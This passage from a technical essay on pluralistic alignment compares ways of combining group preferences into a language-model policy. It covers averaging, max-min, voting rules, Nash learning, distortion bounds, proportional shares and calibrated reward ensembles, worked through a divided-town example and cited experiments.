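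The server combined the rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries with a record of low rewards. The table covers the ranking task, where a position-weighted score of how many answers the model ranked correctly was both the training reward and the measure of success.

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
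|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The plain average did best for the worst-served country, and the minimum did worst on both measures. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, but in its table that figure is the average over countries. Most other differences in the study are also small. When the researchers trained on a different ranking reward, the maximum gave the worst-served country its highest score on this measure. That result is hard to explain except by chance or by the countries largely agreeing.

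This study doesn't test group max-min, because its minimum is pointwise. Its adaptive rule is closer to group max-min, since for rewards between 0 and 1 it behaves much like a weighted average that favors whichever groups have been doing badly. But it switches to a plain average whenever the countries' rewards are similar enough. On two of the prediction task's measures, the rewards were already that similar before reward training began, so the adaptive rule was probably just a plain average there.

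Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, made that switch much stricter and tested three small models on two sets of surveys. They report that this improved the worst group's results by up to 28% over averaging and, in most cases, gave better overall results than the minimum. The minimum is again pointwise, but it may do less damage in these tasks than in the town, because a predicted split of opinion can be a compromise that suits several countries fairly well.

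### Vetoes, boundaries and costs to the majority

Critics can object that group max-min lets the group that is hardest to please determine the policy. Suppose a few residents dislike everything the model says about the street and score A, B and C at −10, −9 and −10. They are always the worst-off group, so they get all the weight. At β = 1, the policy gives B 58% of the time because they mildly prefer it.

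The company can prevent most of this by comparing each group's gain over the reference model instead of its raw reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy then gives A 47% of the time and B 53%, so the unhappy residents move it only 3 points from an even split. But a group that doesn't care about the street can never gain anything, so if there is a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model and training achieves nothing. The company would have to leave such groups out or give some weight to the next-worst-off group. Averaging over many prompts before taking the minimum also helps, because few groups are indifferent to everything.

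Groups can gain by exaggerating their preferences under averaging, as Park and colleagues also point out. Under group max-min, a group can gain by appearing badly off instead. With β = 1 and a neutral reference model, if group 2 doubles its scores, it appears well served and its true expected reward falls from 1.84 to 1.26. If it halves them, its true expected reward rises to 2.40. Its members could halve their group's scores by answering some comparisons at random.

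Another objection is that the rule protects only the groups that someone has chosen to define. If the company groups residents by age, and each age group contains equal numbers from both camps, every age group's average scores are 2, 2 and 1. Always answering A would then count as perfectly fair, although half the residents would get nothing. A size-weighted average of accurate reward models doesn't depend on how residents are grouped, because splitting or merging groups leaves the total unchanged.

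Clustering people by their choices partly addresses this problem, and is probably better than grouping them by demographics, which Son and colleagues note don't necessarily predict what an individual wants from a model. But the developer still decides how many clusters to look for. Smaller groups leave fewer people unprotected within them, but also provide less data for each reward model.

The objection I find hardest to answer in the abstract is about cost, so it helps to put numbers on it.

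Suppose 99 residents score answer A at 4 and answer B at 0, while one resident scores A at 0 and B at 1. Without a KL penalty, group max-min gives A 20% of the time, and everyone averages 0.8. Compared with always answering A, 99 people lose 3.2 points each and one person gains 0.8. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum would reject that trade.

Defenders can reply that the lone resident's score of 1 could reflect careless labeling instead of a weak preference, and that the comparisons don't establish that a point is worth the same to both sides. Trades across prompts also reduce the sacrifice, as in the example of the street and the library. These replies make the extreme case less likely, but they don't justify the trade if the scores are accurate.

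Rules between maximizing the average and maximizing the worst-off group's reward limit this loss directly. Nash welfare weighted by group size would give A 99% of the time and B 1%, matching the share of people on each side. The company could also maximize the weighted average while requiring that no group's expected reward fall below its level before training. In the original town, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no KL penalty, that policy gives A 58% of the time and B 42%. Group 1 then averages 2.33 and group 2 stays at 1.67, whereas maximizing the weighted average without this requirement would give them 4 and 0.

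## Voting rules and contests between answers

A company that sets a minimum reward for each group and then maximizes the weighted average still has to decide how many points for group 1 make up for a point lost by group 2. If it doesn't trust the two scales to match, it can use only the order in which each reward model ranks the answers. Each ranking then becomes a ballot, which the company counts once for every person the model describes. Rankings don't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores, but they don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

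### Majority contests

Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of the town and group 2 makes up 40%. The ballots settle three contests.

| Contest | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| A against C | A | C | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| B against C | C | B | C wins, 60 to 40 |

The majority margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second, so the winner's margin is 0.2 in each contest. An answer that wins all its contests is called a Condorcet winner. Here A is the Condorcet winner, and B loses to every other answer even though it is the favorite of 40% of residents.

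With only two reward models, majority voting always follows the one backed by more people, so the company could get the same result by training on that model alone. If the two groups are the same size, every contest on which the models disagree is a tie, and the votes give training no direction in those contests.

Some developers run such an election unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers keep only the majority's choice from each pair before fitting the reward, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of contests they win. In the town example, A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none, so the fitted reward ranks the evasive answer above the minority's favorite.

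B would have beaten C in the raw votes, with 54%. Group 1 only mildly prefers C to B, so by the Bradley-Terry formula 27% of its members would vote for B, as would 95% of group 2. Noisy votes therefore carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, and the company loses this information when it converts scores into rankings.

### Cycles and maximal lotteries

With three voters, majorities can contradict one another. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example about favorite colors:

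| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but whichever color a model always gives, two of the three voters would prefer one particular other color.

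A maximal lottery randomizes over answers to avoid always choosing one that loses to another. Its expected majority margin against any other distribution is at least zero. Checking it against each single answer is enough, because the margin against a mixture is a weighted average of the margins against single answers. Let r, g and b be the probabilities of red, green and blue. Against a model that always outputs red, the lottery gains when it draws green and loses when it draws blue, so g ≥ b. Similarly, the contests with blue and green require r ≥ g and b ≥ r. All three conditions hold only if each color has a probability of one third.

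That looks like fair representation only because the three rankings are equally common. Suppose instead that 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% Bob's and 25% Carla's. The margins are then 0.5 for red over blue, 0.3 for blue over green and 0.2 for green over red. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives red 30%, green 50% and blue 20%. Green gets a larger share of the replies than red, even though only 35% of people rank green first and 40% rank red first.

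When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, because any policy that sometimes gave another answer would lose to it. In the 60/40 town, the policy always answers A. Group 1 gets 4 and group 2 gets 0, as with averaging under very strong optimization. A 51/49 split would give the same result. If the groups were equal in size, every pairwise margin would be zero and every policy would be a maximal lottery, including one that always gives the evasive C.

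How often the lottery mixes answers therefore depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without ties, the lottery gives only one answer when there is a Condorcet winner and spreads over at least three when there isn't. In their model where each labeler draws a ranking at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks toward zero as the number of answers grows and the number of labelers stays fixed. With three labelers, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. They take this as a hopeful sign that minority preferences can survive without special protection.

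I doubt we can learn much from this result about opinions on real questions. The model keeps the weights within fixed bounds, so no ranking can hold a steady share of the population as the list of answers grows. In the town, 60% of residents share one ranking. Political opinions also tend to have some order. If answers run from strongly for closing the street to strongly against, and residents prefer answers closer to their own position, the median resident's favorite beats every other answer and there is no cycle. Cycles seem more likely where people weigh several unrelated qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length.

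### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) brought this approach to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. A preference model can represent a cycle because it never has to give each answer a single score. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

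max_π min_π′ P(π over π′),

where P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer sampled from π to one sampled from π′. This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. Since the game is symmetric, the solution wins at least half of its contests against any opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is a maximal lottery of the population's preferences, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random.

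In practice both players also pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. The equilibrium then satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(P(y over π*)/β),

which is the formula for the optimal policy from earlier, except that the reward is now an answer's win rate against the policy itself. For the 60/40 town's ballots, with a neutral reference model, β = 0.1 gives A 58%, B 17% and C 25%, and β = 0.01 gives A 99.99%. Win rates only run from 0 to 1, so these values of β aren't comparable with those for the town's scores. But the pattern is familiar. The minority's answer survives only as long as the penalty keeps it there.

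Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, sort the training algorithms by what the policy competes against. The simplest ones maximize the policy's win rate against a fixed set of answers. That amounts to maximizing a Borda score, so the result depends on which alternatives are in the set, as it does with pooled rewards. The others use self-play, in which the policy competes with versions of itself.

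Self-play can cycle when majority preferences do. If green beats red, blue beats green, and red beats blue, a policy that always says red learns to say green, then blue, then red again. For some algorithms, researchers have proved only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. For others, they have proved that the last policy does, which is more useful because a company would release that one.

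Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on three copies of Gemma 2 2B. They invented populations with known preferences among red, green and blue, and sampled 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy as a reward model, the second with PPO on the reward model's scores, and the third by self-play.

| Population | PPO on a pooled reward | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
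| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | Green | Each color about a third of the time |

In the middle row, three of the five people rank blue first, and blue wins both its contests. Red has the higher Borda score because it ranks above another color seven times across the individual ballots, while blue does so six times. Adding green to the list switched the reward-trained model from blue to red, although nobody had changed their mind about red and blue.

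Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this against the pooled reward, but red, the result they object to, is arguably better for the minority. Everybody ranks red first or second, while two people in five rank blue last, so a developer who worries about minorities could reasonably prefer red. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers over answers backed by a narrow majority.

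This is weak evidence about training a chatbot. The experiment used one prompt, three one-word answers, and populations invented to produce the failures. It confirms that the algorithms approximate the rules the theory assigns to them, but it doesn't show how either algorithm would handle real disagreement over long answers.

Voting among reward models has not performed especially well in the limited evidence available. *EvoLM* (2026) combined five small judge models by averaging their scores, by majority vote and by a rule that penalizes disagreement. Adding judges did not improve the training signal. *EvoLM* attributes this to differences in calibration between the judges, and reports that averaging their scores destroyed the rank order. Voting avoids that problem, but majority voting scored under 44% on a benchmark for judges, compared with 50.4% for the rule that penalizes disagreement.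 The judges were probably making different mistakes about the same quality rather than expressing different values, so the result is more relevant to handling errors than to fairness.

### Giving each side its share

Protecting a minority takes a separate requirement, such as the population-proportional alignment proposed by Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Each answer's probability must be at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. In a town where 60% rank A first and 40% rank B first, α = 1 means choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. No rule can guarantee a positive α and also always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing A, the Condorcet winner in this town, would give B zero probability.

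A company that knows the groups can reach α = 1 by drawing a person at random and giving that person's favorite answer. Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information for that. In another town, 40% of residents rank the answers C, B, A, another 40% rank them A, B, C, and the remaining 20% rank them A, C, B. Every contest has the same 60 to 40 result as in the original town, but C is the favorite of 40% of residents and B is nobody's favorite.

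Kim and colleagues use the votes to limit how many people could have each answer as their favorite. People vote for their favorite in every contest it enters, so the share who favor an answer above all others can't exceed u, its lowest vote share in any contest. The proposed policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its u. In the town, u is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for both B and C, so A gets 43%, B 29% and C 29%. C gets as much as B because the votes are consistent with either being the favorite of 40% of people.

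Each group's favorite gets about 71% of its proportional share, a large improvement on zero for group 2. But group 2's expected reward is only 1.43, below the 1.67 it had before training. Even exact proportionality, with A at 60% and B at 40%, would give group 2 only 1.6. A proportional rule divides replies by group size, so it can leave a small group worse off than a neutral model did.

A group can also sometimes gain under this rule by misreporting its preferences. If group 2 claims to prefer A to C, C loses every vote against A, C's u falls to zero, and the policy becomes 60% A and 40% B. Both groups gain in this case. Kim and colleagues prove that a group of share w can't get more than (1 + w)/2 of the replies for its favorite, no matter how it misreports its lower preferences. Fairness is also limited, because with M answers no rule based only on pairwise votes can guarantee every group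 more than 2/M of its proportional share.

The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A pooled reward and Nash learning each gave zero probability to at least one film that somebody had ranked first. Against a randomly chosen film, these two methods won 78% and 77% of contests, respectively. The proportional policy won 60% of such contests and gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. An extra parameter that favors answers with a high u moves the policy smoothly from one extreme to the other.

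The tests on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear-cut. They compared the rule with direct preference optimization but not with Nash learning.

| Task | Proportional rule: lowest fraction of a proportional share | Proportional rule: wins against original model | Direct preference optimization: lowest fraction | Direct preference optimization: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite color, ten answers | 9% | 62% | 0% | 86% |
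| Answers for different levels of expertise | 14% | 76% | 13% | 77% |
| Answers in different styles | 50% | 84% | 38% | 85% |

On the color task, the rule traded many wins for a small gain in proportionality. On the other two tasks, GPT-4.1 both imitated the people and sorted the model's answers into groups, and Kim and colleagues say its errors made the results less clear. They call these findings initial evidence, which seems right.

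### How much average reward the votes can lose

Rules that use only comparisons can also do poorly when judged by average reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure this failure in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the person picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(η(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The parameter η is preference sharpness, or how reliably people pick the answer they like better. (The paper writes it as β, which we use for the strength of the KL penalty.) The town fits this model if we divide its scores by 4 and set η = 4.

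A method's distortion is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is highest. For Nash learning with unlimited data it is

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This approaches 1 as η approaches 0 and is close to η/2 when η is large. At η = 4 it is 2.07, so Nash learning always keeps at least 48% of the best possible average. Sharper preferences make the guarantee worse, because when people rarely waver, their votes reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

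The proof is short. Write t for (1 − e^(−η))/(1 + e^(−η)), the vote margin between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0. Vote margins grow more and more slowly as the gap in utility widens. It follows that an answer worth u to someone beats an answer worth v by a margin of at most

(η/2)u − tv.

Averaging over people and answers gives the same inequality for two policies, with their average utilities in place of u and v. Let the first be the Nash policy and the second the policy with the best average. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any other, so its margin is at least zero. The best average is therefore at most D(η) = (η/2)/t times the Nash policy's average.

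No method can guarantee less distortion if each person contributes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population where every contest is a tie. At η = 4, about 2% of people could value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The special answer has 2.07 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from single votes. A method that links several votes from the same person might, which is another reason to collect such data.

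Optimizing a pooled reward does worse. Without a KL penalty, a strongly optimized policy gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most D(η)², which grows as η² and is 4.3 at η = 4.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a KL penalty, provided that we compare its policy only with policies at least as close to the reference model. For a pooled reward, the penalty means that distortion can grow exponentially with η. In one example, η is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values answer 1 at 0.1, answer 2 at 0 and answer 3 at 1, but 3 people in 10,000 value answer 2 at 1 and the others at 0. Answer 3 makes up 99.99% of the sampled alternatives, so the scores of the other two depend almost entirely on contests with it. Both lose nearly all of these contests, but answer 2 wins slightly more often than answer 1 because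 of the few people who favor it.

This does no harm if the policy can choose answer 3. But if the reference model almost never gives answer 3 and splits its replies between answers 1 and 2, the penalty keeps the policy from choosing answer 3. The policy then settles on answer 2, which has a slightly higher reward than answer 1. The average utility is 0.0003, whereas answer 1 would have given 0.1. The distortion has no limit if the developer doesn't sample the two answers in each comparison independently.

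The example depends on comparisons between answers that differ greatly from the reference model's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad a pooled reward can be when the compared answers match the model's, as they roughly do when a developer samples them from the model before training it. The worst cases may therefore be rare in practice. The guarantee for Nash learning is still valuable because the developer doesn't have to check how the comparisons were sampled.

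Low distortion doesn't protect a minority either. Always answering A gives the 60/40 town its highest possible average, 2.4, so its distortion is 1, the best possible value, even though group 2 gets nothing. Distortion also assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for everybody, so it needs the common scale that voting avoided.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups. The method trains one policy that takes the user's group memberships as input, so it can give answer A to one group and answer B to another. With enough data, no fixed distribution over answers beats the policy by much within any group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest group.

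In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. In both tests, the policy chose from a short fixed list, so neither involved training a language model. Companies would also need to know which groups each user belongs to when the user asks a question, and many won't have that information or won't want to use it.

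### Unanimity and near-duplicates

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have. Unanimity, one of the weakest, requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. A pooled reward satisfies unanimity when every answer can take any score. Dai and Fleisig argue that for reward models, an axiom like this should also hold for answers that nobody has compared. A real reward model can score those answers only from features they share with answers in its training data.

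*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, a large family of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can rank a pair of answers in the opposite order from everyone in the population. In an extreme case, length is the only feature. Suppose everyone prefers a 20-word answer to a 200-word one, and the 200-word answer to a clumsy 190-word one. The two comparisons with the short answer involve much larger differences in length, so the fit rewards brevity and ranks the clumsy answer above the 200-word one.

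Adding features makes such failures less crude but doesn't rule them out. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of reward model, and Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy also found a reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss that restores unanimity. Averaging separate reward models can't introduce this failure, because if every model scores one answer above another, so does any average with positive weights. This guarantee applies only when each model ranks the two answers correctly on its own.

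Near-duplicate answers cause a different problem. Halpern and colleagues call a reward-learning method robust to them if a slightly reworded answer gets nearly the same score as the original and adding it barely changes any other score. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, as the earlier paraphrase example suggests. Maximal lotteries handle exact copies perfectly, since the copy and the original split the original's probability, but a tiny difference between the two versions can have a large effect.

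If the town's groups are equal and residents cast noisy votes, A and B tie and both beat C, so any mixture of A and B is a maximal lottery. If a new wording of B then wins 50.1% of the votes against both A and the old wording, it beats every other answer, and the maximal lottery always selects it. A KL penalty makes the change gradual, but if a company optimizes strongly, its policy could stop presenting the case for closing the street because the case against it was better worded.

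### Voting on policies

The company can have each reward model rank whole policies by their expected reward, instead of ranking individual answers. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) develop this idea in *Policy Aggregation*. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure a policy's place in a reward model's ranking by the volume of the set of policies that the model scores lower. This lets them apply familiar voting rules, including the Borda count.

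In the town, the possible policies form a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. For each of four policies, the table shows the share of the triangle that each group likes less than that policy. The last column averages the two groups' shares, weighted by group size (60% and 40%), which gives a Borda count over policies.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Weighted average |
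|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Always C | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 79% | 52% | 68% |

The last policy has the highest Borda count of any in the triangle. When people voted on answers, every reply went to A, but when the same people vote on policies with the same scores, the replies are split in proportion to the sizes of the groups. If the company preferred to maximize the worse of the two groups' rankings, it would choose the even split.

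Ballots on policies also carry some information about how strongly each group prefers one answer to another. If both groups scored C at 2.5, each would prefer always giving C to 62.5% of policies and the even split to only 40%, so the compromise would win. Ballots on answers would not change. The result still doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of either group's scores, because shifting or stretching them doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected reward. The drawback, as with normalized rewards, is that a group that hardly cares about the street counts as much per person as one that cares a great deal.

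*Policy Aggregation* deals with finite decision problems, where a computer can estimate these volumes. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so someone would first have to reduce them to a short list of positions, and the outcome would depend on that list. For example, entering two wordings of B as separate answers changes the shape of the set of policies, which changes how much of the set each group likes less than a given policy.

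## Keeping several policies instead of one

Every rule so far, including the vote on policies, produces a single policy. A company with a reward model for each group could instead train a separate policy for each group and choose which policy's answer to give only when a resident asks about the street. Under strong optimization, group 1's policy always gives an answer in favor of closing the street, and group 2's always gives one against it.

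If the company draws one of the two policies at random for each request, each group's expected reward is 2, the same as when a single policy splits evenly between A and B. If it shows both replies, residents can find the one they want but have more to read. If it lets residents choose a policy, everyone who chooses gets replies worth 4. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these uses and also suggests distilling the replies into one consensus statement.

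### Pairwise calibration

Training a policy for each group normally requires knowing the groups. Halpern and colleagues instead look for a small set of reward functions that reproduces the vote on every pair of answers, whoever cast the votes. Their ensemble is a list of reward functions with weights that sum to one. For two answers to a prompt, let p* be the share of people who prefer the first, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

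E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers sampled from the model before reward training.

In the 60/40 town from the previous section, every vote between two answers splits 60 to 40. The two groups' reward functions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, are perfectly calibrated to these votes. A single reward function can only predict a unanimous vote for one answer in each pair, so even if it always picks the majority's answer, its error is 0.4², or 0.16.

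Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough for an error of ε. If we pick k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k, then p̂ for any pair of answers is the share of those k people who prefer the first. Its mean is p* and its variance is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected error is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice of k people has an error no larger than that. Setting k to 1/(4ε), rounded up, gives the result.

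The number of reward functions needed doesn't depend on how many people or prompts there are, but it grows quickly with the accuracy required. The theorem guarantees an error of 0.01, which allows a typical miss of 10 percentage points, with 25 reward functions. Cutting the typical miss to 5 points takes 100. The proof also gives no way to find the reward functions, since nobody has a record of anyone's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with exactly known vote shares, so no method is likely to stay fast as the list of answers grows.

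### Fitting an ensemble to votes

Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time. They train the first to match the share of people who preferred each answer. They then subtract the ensemble's prediction from the true share for each pair, train the next reward model on the difference, and refit all the weights.

In the 60/40 town, the first reward model would learn the majority's ranking, A, C, B. It prefers the winner of every contest, so the ensemble predicts 100% where the true share is 60%. The difference of −40 percentage points trains the second reward model to prefer the loser of every contest, which gives it the ranking B, C, A. The best weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the method recovers both groups even though nothing in its input identifies them.

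The researchers tested the method on four datasets in which several judges had compared the same answers, starting each reward model from Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Judges per pair | Average share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

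The judges in PersonalLLM are reward models, while those in the other datasets are people. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error on every dataset than the best possible single reward function, which sides with the majority on every pair. Improvement tapered off at around six reward models.

This result is notable because the reward models are imperfect, and their mistakes could easily have erased the advantage. But the comparison favors ensembles, because a single reward function has to favor one option even when the vote is tied. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60% vote with a small gap between two scores. Halpern and colleagues have good reason to ignore the size of this gap, because a strongly optimized policy does not depend on it either. Their results therefore support using an ensemble to train policies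 more than using one to predict votes.

### From calibrated rewards to varied policies

Halpern and colleagues did not train those policies in their experiment. To check that the reward models within an ensemble differed, they used the starting model to sample 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and had every reward model rank them. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between pairs of reward models, τ ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR.

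Low agreement is a weak sign of different values, because a reward model that ranked answers at random would also score about 0. The lower error on held-out prompts shows that the reward models learned something real, but not that they learned different opinions. When the researchers asked whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all ranked cautious, neutral answers highest, and those answers differed mainly in tone and emphasis. Every candidate answer came from the same model, so the reward models could only rank views that model already expressed. Policies fine-tuned on separate reward models could differ more, or they could exploit errors in those reward models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, sets a higher standard for claims of distributional pluralism, which is evidence that answers appear about as often as people support them and that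 no supported answer has disappeared.

Even perfect calibration doesn't ensure this. The section on voting described another town with the same 60 to 40 results, where 40% of residents rank C first and nobody ranks B first. The fitting method would receive the same votes and return the same two reward functions. Drawing from their policies would give that town B in 40% of replies and C in almost none. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that learning how many people like each answer best would require richer data, such as rankings of several answers.

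Careless votes cause a similar problem, because a well-calibrated ensemble matches all the votes, including the mistaken ones. If 10% of labelers click the wrong button, the ensemble gives about 10% of its weight to the worse answer, even when all the labelers agree on which answer is better.

Combining the policies' outputs at the end can also undo the separation. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, keeps a language model for each community and passes their outputs to another model that writes the answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that this system put too much probability on one option when opinion was divided. In one example, the system favored one option even though none had more than 30% support among people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the system assumes each community's model represents its population well, which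 is hard to test.

### One policy with a setting

Keeping a separate model for each view takes more resources as the number of views grows. A steerable policy is a single model that takes the user's preferences as input. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, represent a user's preferences as a direction in the space of rewards and write it into the system prompt. A user who wants helpful but short answers might have weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. During training, the model writes several answers for a randomly chosen direction, and the researchers fine-tune it on the answer with the highest weighted score. With Mistral-7B, this let users trade length against helpfulness while the model stayed competitive with one trained by direct preference optimization.

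In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also write the weights into the prompt, but they train the model by direct preference optimization on pairs of its own answers, favoring the answer with the higher weighted score. On an assistant task and a summarization task, this produced better trade-offs than rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method described earlier. The strongest competitor was a version of rewarded soups whose specialist models were trained with the same preference method. It reached the highest score on each single reward but offered worse compromises between them, because each specialist did badly on the reward it wasn't trained on. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to follow weights in its prompt accepts them in plain words, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful".

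Liang and colleagues train a shared model with a separate learned prefix for each reward, then add up the weighted outputs for each token before sampling. They call this mixing policies, but it amounts to taking a geometric mean of the policies rather than drawing one at random. A further term steers away from answers that fail on any reward. Users can change the weights without retraining. At equal weights, though, the policy would behave much like one trained on an averaged reward, and favor a compromise where there is one.

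Most people don't know their own weights, so a system has to infer them. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), researchers inferred the weights of two simulated users over 29 rewards, then trained a summarization policy on each set of weights. Excluding ties, the two users preferred their personalized policies to a policy trained on equal weights 98% and 85% of the time. Neither user clearly preferred the personalized policy to a merge of existing specialist models based on the inferred weights, which takes much less compute. A model played each user and judged the summaries, so the test shows that inferred weights can change a policy in the intended direction, but not that real people would be as satisfied.

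A possibly simpler alternative is to train one ordinary policy and rely on instructions such as "argue against closing the street". In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how one-sided training affects a model's ability to follow such instructions. They used questions about everyday decisions in which each of two actions expresses one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end.

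The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when given no instruction. With further training, they also stopped following instructions to choose the other side, and they became worse at recognizing which of the two actions expressed it. Refusals explained only a small share of the failures. For Llama-3.1, both abilities fell almost to zero, but a short round of training on recognition questions brought both above 90% and left the default answers largely unchanged. The recognition questions had nearly the same wording as the instructions, so part of the recovery may reflect practice with similar prompts.

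For the divided town, this means a company can't assume a policy trained on an averaged reward will still argue for the losing side on request. It should include such requests in training and test how the policy handles them. The experiments were deliberately more extreme than real training, which combines many goals. The ability to take the other side also lasted longer when models answered in their own words.

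### Learning from an anonymous crowd

The strongest test of steering from anonymous votes used robots and simulated driving instead of language models. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) starts with votes on pairs of recorded movements. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's. It then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most, and keeps each direction and its opposite.

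A new user compares some recordings, and each direction gets a weight based on how well it predicts that user's choices. The weighted sum becomes the user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

This avoids part of the difficulty with anonymous data. In the town, votes for A over B and votes for B over A would lie along one line, in opposite directions. The company needs only the line, because a new resident's own vote then shows which direction to use. The number of people who hold each view doesn't matter when the policy serves one user at a time.

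Kalra and colleagues compared the method with and without voters' identities. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted the robot to do one particular job, such as opening the microwave.

| | Two possible jobs | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting preferences, single reward | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| Accuracy, known identities | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy, anonymous votes | 90% | 83% | 72% |
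| Success at the job, single reward | 27% | 18% | 0% |
| Success, known identities | 83% | 80% | 66% |
| Success, anonymous votes | 33% | 24% | 5% |

The anonymous version predicted preferences nearly as well as the version with identities, but its policies usually failed at the task. It did better on a simpler task, moving a robot arm to one of four targets, with an average reward of 28.6, compared with 31.7 with identities and 16.7 for a single reward. A reward function can therefore rank recorded examples correctly and still train poor policies. This is also a reason to be cautious about the ensembles of Halpern and colleagues. *P-GenRM* (2026), which develops a personalized reward model for chatbots, likewise treats testing the trained policy as essential.

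### When a compromise is better for everyone

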